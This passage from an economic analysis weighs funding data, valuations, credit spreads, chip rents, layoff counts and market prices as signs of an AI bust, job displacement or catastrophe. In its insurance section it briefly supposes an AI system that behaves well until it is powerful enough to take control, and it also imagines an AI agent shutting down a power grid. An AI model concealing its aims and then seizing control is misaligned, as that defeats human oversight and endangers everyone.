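The correction reverses the trend. The recorded count was about 4% below the pace of 2025, but the estimated count was 18% above it. Dominguez reports that the number of deals worldwide fell by 23% in the first nine months of the year, but part of that fall may disappear as late reports come in. The dollar totals change less because a $65 billion round is unlikely to be missed.

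A threshold for funding should therefore use either estimated counts or figures at least a few quarters old. The estimates depend on how late companies reported in the past, and waiting for older figures makes a warning much less useful.

### Why headline valuations run high

The post-money formula values every share the same as the newest ones, which often carry special rights. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) used legal filings to examine these rights at 135 American unicorns, private companies with headline valuations of at least $1 billion. Some companies had promised to repay their newest investors before all other shareholders, and others had guaranteed them a minimum return if the company went public. After valuing each class of share separately, Gornall and Strebulaev found that the headline valuations were on average 48%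 too high and that almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

Suppose that a company with 90 million ordinary shares sells 10 million new ones at $100 each. The headline valuation is

100 million shares × $100 = $10 billion

If someone buys the company, the new investors can either take back their $1 billion before anyone else gets paid or share equally in the proceeds. Suppose the company will sell for either $12 billion or $0.8 billion, with equal probability, and ignore interest and any reward for risk.

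| Outcome | Company sells for | Each new share gets | Each ordinary share gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | $12 billion | $120 | $120 |
| Failure | $0.8 billion | $80 | $0 |
| Average | $6.4 billion | $100 | $60 |

The investors paid a fair price, because their shares are worth $100 on average. But the company is worth $6.4 billion, so the headline valuation is 56% too high.

The right to be repaid first matters only if the company might sell for less than its headline valuation, so the bias tends to be worst when investors are worried. A struggling company can avoid a down round by offering investors stronger rights, which keep the share price from falling while the company's real value drops. In a column for PitchBook's report, J.P. Morgan's Ginger Chambless writes that start-ups outside the favoured group are often keeping the terms of their rounds private, and that undisclosed terms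 often accompany investor protections of this kind or flat or down rounds.

Stronger companies may instead be undervalued. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation looks low in hindsight, since six months later stock-market investors paid a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion.

Valuations also go out of date, because a company that cannot raise money keeps its last headline figure until it tries again. In the meantime, existing shareholders sometimes sell to other investors. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount in such sales. These secondary prices are a useful check on headline valuations, although the sellers may be unusually short of cash.

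### Suppliers that finance their customers

Funding and revenue figures sometimes count the same money. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on that company's chips, AI funding and the chip maker's revenue both rise by $10 billion, even though nobody outside the industry has paid for anything.

Huxiu reports that Nvidia put more than $40 billion into shares of AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud companies tie their investments to long-term contracts for their services. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers. In April Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). PitchBook found that corporate investors took part in deals that made up 82.6% of American venture funding in the first half of the year. Their own share of the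 funding was smaller, because other investors put money into the same deals.

Suppliers can also support a customer's borrowing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to raise about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing power through notes that would stay off the company's balance sheet. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing capacity, would protect some lenders if the equipment proved to be worth less than expected.

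These arrangements can make commercial sense. A supplier knows its customers' plans better than most investors do, so its willingness to invest may be good evidence of future demand. But the support can disappear when it is most needed. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their own customers, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed. The most informative funding figure would leave out suppliers' money, but companies rarely publish enough detail to calculate it.

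### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's stock-market filing is a much more reliable source on its revenue than leaks to the press, though the quarterly results are unaudited. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
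| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Customers were clearly paying, since revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but costs and prices showed signs of strain. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. The IMF warned that if competition keeps forcing prices down, AI companies could sell far more and still fail to cover their costs.

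The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to any of this, because most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are debts that the holders can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, the company in effect owes more, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's rising value would therefore have registered as a warning in an indicator based on net losses.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks, such as the Wall Street Journal's report that revenue was flat, which unsettled investors on 4 December. If annualised revenue of about $50 billion was 20% below OpenAI's ambitious internal target, the target must have been around $62 billion. Two flat months are a marked change for a company whose sales had grown by 50% in the previous quarter. The Journal's sources blamed the slowdown on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

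Annualised revenue normally means the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year. This estimate can be accurate. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, and the company's actual revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was $46.4 billion. OpenAI's method is more complicated. Landymore describes it as current subscription income plus a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, and OpenAI declined to explain it to Forlini.

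The method used to calculate revenue can affect the reported figure more than the underlying trend does. In October OpenAI gave investors documents that put its annualised revenue at just under $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier press reports had suggested. Blake attributes the gap to methodology. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that revenue had fallen sharply.

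OpenAI's flat revenue is also weak evidence about the industry. Its customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google, which would hurt OpenAI without reducing total spending on AI. Adding up the companies' revenues would help, but the companies do not all count sales the same way. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer may report $100 of revenue and another $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports the full amount the customer pays.

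### Commitments, debt and the price of default

Revenue has to be judged against what companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

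The sum is less alarming in the short run. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that only $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its IPO. The later payments depend on growth that has not happened yet. The amount due in the next year or two, compared with cash and revenue, is a more useful early warning than the headline total.

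Bond prices give a daily estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. The credit spread is the extra yield that lenders demand from a risky company than from a safe one. CoreWeave borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out the chips in them. Its bonds yielded 15% in October 2026, when Dominguez put the rate for investment-grade companies, which are unlikely to default, at about 6%.

Suppose that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, a common assumption, and that p is the yearly probability of default. A lender who cares only about the average return is indifferent between the two kinds of bond when

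1.15 × (1 − 0.6p) = 1.06, which gives p ≈ 0.13

A 13% yearly chance of default compounds to about 50% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because lenders also want extra return for taking risks and for holding bonds that may be hard to sell.

A credit default swap insures against the same event. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Insuring $10 million of bonds at 8% a year would cost $800,000 a year and pay $6 million if the company defaulted and bondholders recovered 40%. A 13% chance each year of losing 60% means an average loss of about 8% a year, so the premium should be close to the credit spread. If it were much lower, traders could buy both the bond and the insurance and earn a high return with little risk. Swaps have standard terms, which makes companies easier to compare, but some trade rarely.

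Credit spreads have an advantage over share prices as a sign of a bust. A shareholder may pay a high price for a small chance of enormous profits, but a lender gets no more than the agreed interest and repayment however well AI turns out. Spreads therefore depend mostly on the risk of default. Because they are measured against government yields, they also exclude changes in those yields, which AI borrowing may be partly causing.

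Credit spreads work best as indicators for companies with a lot of debt. Microsoft could lose heavily on data centres and still repay its lenders, so its spread might hardly move in a bust that ruined CoreWeave. High yields can also help cause the failure that lenders fear. A data-centre builder with $10 billion of debt pays $600 million a year in interest at 6% and $1.5 billion at 15%, and Dominguez reports that the builders' business plans need rates near 6%. One of these builders, Firmus, has already withdrawn its IPO.

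### Chip rental prices

Rental prices show whether there is demand for the computing power that this money has bought. They don't depend on a company's accounting methods, and a supplier's investment in its customers affects them only indirectly. They also determine whether the owners of data centres can pay their debts. At the August price of $6.17 an hour, a B200 chip rented out for 80% of the year earns about $43,000. At $3.50 it would earn about $24,500, while the interest on the loan that paid for it would stay the same.

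The gap between short-term and long-term prices for computing power also helps show whether chips are scarce. In its filing, Anthropic wrote that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Customers pay extra for immediate access when chips are scarce. In a glut, owners of idle chips would accept almost any price above their running costs, so short-term rents would probably fall below those in older contracts. The higher short-term price Anthropic reported is evidence against a glut in the autumn of 2026, even though chip shares had dropped well below their June peak.

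A fall in rents could mean that demand had weakened or that suppliers had installed many new and better chips. It would also affect companies differently. CoreWeave would earn less on chips without long-term contracts, while Anthropic would pay less for short-term computing power but might be left paying above-market prices under its long-term contracts.

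## The case for employment and layoff counts

AI displacement harms workers, so the most direct way to measure it is to count how many are employed and how many are laid off. Unlike share prices, these figures do not depend on investors' guesses. Governments have also collected employment figures through many recessions and earlier waves of automation, so analysts can compare the effects of AI with those of past disruptions.

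The US unemployment rate, the broadest figure, shows no sign of mass displacement. It was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Economists disagree mainly about smaller groups of workers and about jobs employers might have created without AI.

### How each count works

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the layoffs that American employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times the October number, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than a year earlier, even though total cuts fell by 41%.

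One large announcement can cause much of a jump like November's. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year before, and Ohio employers announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Its announcement probably accounts for most of the consumer-products total and perhaps for most of the AI total. Those workers would lose their jobs over several years, but Challenger counts the cuts in the month they are announced.

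The AI total is also small compared with ordinary job loss. Wolf Street's *The US Labor Market Confounds with its Countercurrents* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 210,500 a week in March, or about 900,000 a month. November's AI-attributed cuts equal about 2% of that monthly figure.

Legally required notices are harder to exaggerate than press releases. The WARN Act, a 1988 federal law, requires most American companies with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a site closure or mass layoff. The notices miss small firms and gradual cuts, and the law does not require employers to explain why they are cutting jobs. New York added a question about automation to its form in 2025, but the state still relies on the employer's answer.

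Household surveys cover people who are on no employer's payroll, such as the self-employed and graduates looking for a first job. The main American one, the Current Population Survey, interviews about 60,000 households a month and produces the unemployment rate, which the Sahm rule uses to signal recessions. Its sample is too small to track a group as narrow as young accountants. The survey can also be interrupted. Georgia CEO's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute* (2026) reports that the government shutdown left no household data for October 2025.

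The government's monthly survey of employers covers far more workers. It produced the figure of 165,000 new jobs that surprised forecasters in early November. The survey records workers' industry but not their age or occupation, and statisticians later correct it against tax records. Korn Ferry's *More Evidence of a ‘White-Collar Recession’* describes a correction that removed 818,000 jobs, about 502,000 of them in finance, information, and professional and business services, the industries where economists look for AI's effects. Private payroll companies also record each worker's age and job title, but only for their customers' employees.

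Job postings may give the earliest sign of displacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. However, some research suggests that AI leads employers to post more openings that they have little intention of filling, so postings could stay steady while hiring fell.

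### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that remained ADP customers from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

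Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would be 110% of its old level instead of 89%:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but it used a different method, so that figure can't be compared directly with the newer ones. By the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now tracks these trends monthly.

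The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is good evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

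Critics have proposed other causes, including interest rates, remote work (which makes it harder to train beginners) and the pandemic's damage to education. The economists tested each one by comparing occupations that were similar in that respect. The table shows the change in employment for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. An estimate is usually convincing if it is at least twice its standard error.

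| Adjustment | Relative change, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, but it is unclear whether the adjusted figure is more accurate. It is if graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The interest-rate result is also less reassuring than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

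Timing is another difficulty, because jobs exposed to AI boomed for young people during the pandemic. They gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs and have since lost about 30. Roughly 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The decline also continued long after a return to normal should have ended.

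The most serious objection is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points, within the margin of error of zero, in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Government payroll-type records do show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. Young people have probably found it harder to enter exposed occupations, but 19% is likely too high for the whole country.

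### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University takes a different approach, asking whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than it did when computers and the internet spread. Its index of dissimilarity compares each occupation's share of all workers, s, at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ|s_later − s_earlier|

If 2% of all workers move from clerical jobs to nursing and nothing else changes, D is 2%. The factor of one half keeps each move from being counted twice, once in the occupation that shrinks and once in the one that grows.

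In an article for Brookings, a think tank, the Yale researchers reported that the labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. An update in early 2026 reached the same conclusion and described anxiety about AI's effects on jobs as "largely speculative," according to Fortune (2026). The comparison with earlier technologies helps because occupations are always changing, and a graph starting in 2022 could make ordinary change look like an effect of AI.

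The writer Dave Friedman objects that the tools are too blunt to pick up what AI is doing. A rough calculation supports this. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among them is therefore at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1.1% of all jobs

Even if all those jobs had moved to another occupation, D would rise by only about one point. If companies replaced young programmers with older ones, D would not rise at all, because it doesn't measure age. It also would not rise if programmers' work changed completely but their job titles stayed the same. The Yale result is strong evidence against sudden mass displacement, but it does not contradict the payroll study.

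### The missing white-collar jobs

Layoff counts omit jobs that companies never create, so economists estimate those losses by comparing employment with a trend. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

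Irwin and Brown add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The fall is a count of actual jobs, but the 1.5 million depends on which trend the researchers extend:

missing jobs = starting jobs × (1 + expected growth)^years − actual jobs

A hypothetical industry had 10 million workers at the end of 2019, 10.6 million at a hiring peak at the end of 2022, and 10.2 million at the end of 2026.

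| Baseline | Expected jobs in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth a year from 2019 | 11.49 million | 1.29 million |
| 1% growth a year from 2019 | 10.72 million | 520,000 |
| 0.3% growth a year from 2019 | 10.21 million | 10,000 |
| 1% growth a year from the 2022 peak | 11.03 million | 830,000 |

An analyst might get a baseline growth rate of 2% by using only a few good years, or 1% by including a recession. The 0.3% baseline could be right if growth was about to slow anyway, for instance because fewer people were reaching working age. Starting from the peak treats temporary over-hiring as normal and adds 310,000 missing jobs to the estimate based on 1% growth.

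The real estimate is just as sensitive. Lowering expected growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year over the nearly seven years since 2019 would eliminate all 1.5 million missing jobs. The 2005–2019 trend is fairly cautious, since it includes the financial crisis. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, instead used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. Levanon found about 3 million jobs missing in early 2026, or about 8% of the expected total, which implies a total of around 37.5 million. Levanon was evidently counting a larger set of jobs, so the choice of trend explains only part of the difference between the two estimates.

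Levanon argues persuasively that over-hiring by technology companies cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it. Levanon also points out that the gap keeps widening, even though the after-effects of the pandemic should be fading. This is weaker evidence, because the trend line rises by about 700,000 jobs a year. If employment had stayed flat after late 2022, the gap would have reached more than 2 million by early 2026 without any new cause.

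The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. White-collar employment stopped growing around the time ChatGPT appeared, before many companies could have reorganised their work around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the job losses began long before AI advances threatened wider job losses. The November report names higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. AI may have become more important since, but a single gap measured from 2019 cannot separate the early years from the later ones.

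### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' explanations do not reliably solve this problem, because employers have reasons to mislead. A company that is short of customers may blame AI for layoffs to look innovative, a practice known as "AI washing." Another may describe AI-driven cuts as a reorganisation to avoid a backlash from staff and the public. Amazon, for example, attributed large cuts to a drive against bureaucracy while it was expanding in AI. Fortune takes the Yale findings as some support for Amazon's account, but economy-wide figures cannot establish why one company cut jobs.

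AI's share of announced cuts jumped from about 3% in October to 28% in November, too large a rise in one month to be explained by better AI systems alone. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, thinks it is more important that consumer-products makers and insurers now cite AI, as technology companies already did. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for their industry, though not all were because of AI. "Market and economic conditions" remained the most common reason across all industries, at 33%.

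Employers' answers about why they cut jobs can be misleading even when they are honest. Suppose a translation agency dismisses its translators after losing half its clients to AI. The agency would truthfully blame weak demand, so the count would miss a clear case of displacement. A software company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres might truthfully blame AI, although AI is not doing the work of anyone who left.

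A layoff can also have several causes, which a single label can't capture. A company that hired too many people in 2021 and faces higher interest costs may have wanted to shrink for years, and AI may now let it do so without losing output. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast that layoff plans should name the work that AI changes. If employers did this, researchers could check whether they later hired other people to do the same work, which would be much better evidence than a one-word reason.

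### Job counts during a bust or a catastrophe

Job counts are a poor guide to an investment bust. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier. Some of those companies may have needed fewer programmers because AI writes code well, while others may have cut staff to save money because their AI products were not selling. A bust would eventually eliminate jobs in chip making and data-centre construction too, but companies would usually run short of funding first.

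Employment and layoff counts have almost no bearing on the risk of an AI catastrophe, which could begin while employment is high. They are also a poor measure of AI capability. Over the 18 months that Todd examined, AI advanced much faster than most forecasters had expected but had no large effect on employment. Companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous as soon as someone misuses it, even if no employer has adopted it.

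## The case that markets cannot price an AI catastrophe

Sceptics argue that even well-informed, forward-looking traders would leave the danger of an AI catastrophe out of market prices. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and shareholders can ignore most of the harm their company might do to other people. Investors who correctly foresee a rare disaster are also likely to lose money for years before it happens.

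### Bets that pay out after extinction

A contract that pays a dollar if AI causes human extinction is worthless to its buyer, even one who thinks extinction likely, because nobody would be left to spend the dollar. A seller keeps the purchase price in every future where money is useful, so competition between sellers should push the price down to almost zero. Someone might still buy at 2 cents, but only as a bet that a more frightened trader will later pay 4 cents.

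Selling shares short has the same flaw. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, doubt that short selling would have worked in the Cuban missile crisis, because a nuclear war that made share prices collapse might also have killed the short seller.

Comparing companies' share prices doesn't help either. If two companies would earn their profits at the same time, growing fear of extinction should lower both share prices by the same proportion, as with the two bonds Andrews and Farboodi compared. This should hold even if one company makes AI chips and the other sells groceries.

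One way around the problem is to pay the person predicting catastrophe up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists at the start of 2030. The bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so it relies on the same reasoning as the argument about real yields. Yudkowsky benefits from being right only if he spends the money before the catastrophe, and Caplan has to trust him to repay it.

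### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

People would survive most catastrophes and could collect on a bet. But a company's share price reflects only the company's own losses, and limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. They do not have to pay whatever else the company owes its victims.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion with no debts announces a project that has a 99% chance of adding $5 billion to its value and a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to the public. If the disaster happens, the victims sue and take the whole company.

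Expected value of the shares = 0.99 × $105 billion + 0.01 × $0 = $103.95 billion

Expected gain to society = 0.99 × $5 billion − 0.01 × $10,000 billion = −$95.05 billion

The share price should rise by almost 4%, although the project is terrible for society. It would rise for any probability of disaster below 5/105, or about 4.8%. The $10 trillion does not appear in the first calculation because once the harm exceeds the company's value, shareholders lose the same amount whether the harm is $200 billion or $10 trillion.

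Large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so they would bear some of the harm to others. This is a reasonable objection, but the effect on prices would be very hard to see. If half of the $10 trillion fell on other companies in a stock market worth $60 trillion, the 1% risk would reduce the market's value by about $50 billion, or less than a tenth of 1%.

Companies' filings suggest that they distinguish between the two kinds of loss. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.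 In one of the undisclosed cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

Companies' disclosure of most other risks has improved greatly since ChatGPT's release, but they still omitted 96% of the harms to society that occurred from 2024 onwards. This fits the sceptics' view that investors hear about a harm only when someone can make the company pay for it. The evidence is indirect because Allmendinger and colleagues studied companies' disclosures, not their share prices.

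### Why a correct prediction may not pay

Investors who spot a neglected danger can in principle correct the price by betting on it, but they may lose money for years first. Suppose a survivable AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a one-year contract that pays a dollar if it happens costs half a cent. The contract pays out twice its cost on average. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so a fund manager who bought the contract every year would probably lose the whole stake ten times in a row. Few clients would wait that long. A single ten-year contract would avoid the yearly losses but tie up the money.

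### The Challenger explosion

Investors have sometimes been remarkably good at assessing a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. By 11:52, so many people wanted to sell shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, compared the four main contractors:

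| Company | Role | Share price change that day | Share of sales from NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.9% | 18.2% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.3% | 11.0% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.5% | 11.9% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.1% | 8.5% |

A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Thiokol depended on NASA more than the other three companies did, but Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5% in its share price. Thiokol actually lost about $200 million in market value, close to their estimate of what the disaster eventually cost it. The market's speed and accuracy are impressive, although a random guess among the four companies would have been right a quarter of the time.

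However, Thiokol's shares gave no warning of the explosion. NASA and Thiokol had known about the weak seals for at least a year, and Thiokol engineers recommended postponing the launch that morning. Analysts at the brokerage Kidder Peabody had been optimistic about the company the day before. The $200 million also reflected Thiokol's losses, not the harm to others. The largest part was about $150 million in lost profit on a later NASA contract, while Thiokol's settlements with the astronauts' families came to $7 million.

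### Calm markets in 1914 and 1962

A much larger disaster surprised investors in 1914. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, and Austria declared war on Serbia a month later. Government bond yields should rise when investors fear default or wartime inflation, but Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, shows that most barely moved until the final week:

| Government | Yield on 26 June | Yield on 24 July | Yield on 31 July |
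|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Only Austrian yields rose much before 24 July. Russian yields did not move, though Russia defaulted within four years. The London Stock Exchange then closed for five months, so even investors who had bet on war might have struggled to collect their winnings.

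A defender of markets could reply that the war really was unlikely until late July, so the calm was no mistake. Ferguson has some sympathy with this. If such well-informed people did not see the war coming, historians who trace it through decades of growing tension may be making it look more predictable than it was. But investors may also have become complacent. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson, 2006) found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

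Investors reacted faster in the 1930s. They sold German bonds almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in 1933, and French bonds from 1935. Many of them remembered how much the previous war had cost bondholders, whereas no investor today has lived through an AI catastrophe.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a closer parallel to AI, because it could have killed the investors themselves. On 23 October, the day after President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles, the Dow Jones average fell 10.54 points. Time called this its biggest drop in four months and reported that gold had reached its highest price of the year. Burdekin and Siklos point out that American shares had fallen further on single days in May and June. They quote an estimate that the crisis cost the market about 7%, most of which it recovered before the Soviet Union backed down.

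*The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) takes the flat market during the 13-day crisis as a sign that the world may not have been on the brink of war. Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort from small market reactions, because even a slightly higher risk of apocalypse is dreadful. The arithmetic supports this warning, since if nuclear war would have made shares worthless, a 3% chance of it should have lowered prices by only about 3%, no more than an ordinary bad week. Investors might also have seen a much larger chance of war and kept their shares anyway, because cash would have been equally useless afterwards, so we can't tell from the price how likely they thought war was.

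Burdekin and Siklos argue that fear did affect prices. They found that greater uncertainty went with larger losses on the worst 1% of trading days in the United States, Canada and Mexico. But they calculated uncertainty from share returns, so this is weak evidence that investors were thinking about nuclear war. They also cite research that found a small rise in births nine months later in states near Cuba, which suggests that some people took the danger seriously in ways that would not show up in share prices.

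Thiokol's investors had an easier task than investors in 1914 or 1962. The accident had already happened, they had only four companies to consider, and anyone who chose correctly could act on it within minutes. Investors might do equally well after an AI agent shut down a power grid, identifying the responsible developer long before an official inquiry did. Estimating the chance of such an accident beforehand is much harder, and after an accident that nobody survived, there would be no time to correct the price.

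### Insurance and other replies

Some reply to the sceptics that markets could price smaller disasters and extrapolate. Suppose contracts imply that the yearly chance of an AI accident is 8% for damage of at least $1 billion, 2% for $10 billion and 0.5% for $100 billion. If the probability kept falling by a factor of four with each tenfold increase in damage, the chance of an accident costing at least $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, would be about 0.008%. If it only halved at each step beyond $100 billion, the chance would be about 0.06%, eight times as high. Traders cannot tell from the prices of the smaller contracts which pattern is right. Extinction might also come without a series of smaller accidents, for instance from a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control.

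Insurers have a direct financial reason to predict disasters. According to Ferguson, the earliest symptom of the 1914 crisis was a rise in the cost of insuring ships. Premiums for AI liability insurance could be a similar indicator, since they should rise if insurers expect more or worse accidents.

In 2025 and 2026, some insurers moved to exclude AI from their policies. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being unrelated, and one concern is that a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Other firms saw an opportunity to insure AI risks.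 The start-up Armilla, for example, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly.

When an insurer excludes AI risks from a policy, there is no premium for them to track. The exclusion suggests that the insurer finds AI hard to price, but the claims at issue are mostly lawsuits over wrong or harmful output, not mass deaths. Policy limits also keep premiums from reflecting the worst outcomes, much as limited liability does with share prices. A policy that pays at most $50 million should cost the same whether an equally likely accident would do $50 million or $50 trillion of damage.

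Catastrophe bonds can raise more money. Investors might put $100 million into safe assets held by a trustee and earn interest plus a premium of 6% a year. If a specified disaster happens, the $100 million goes to the insurer that issued the bond. Investors who accept these terms presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is below about 6%, since they also want to be paid for taking the risk. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer can collect without relying on anyone else to stay solvent. Insurers have sold such bonds for cyberattacks since 2023. An AI catastrophe would be harder to define in a contract, and the catastrophe-bond market, worth tens of billions of dollars, would be far too small to cover one.

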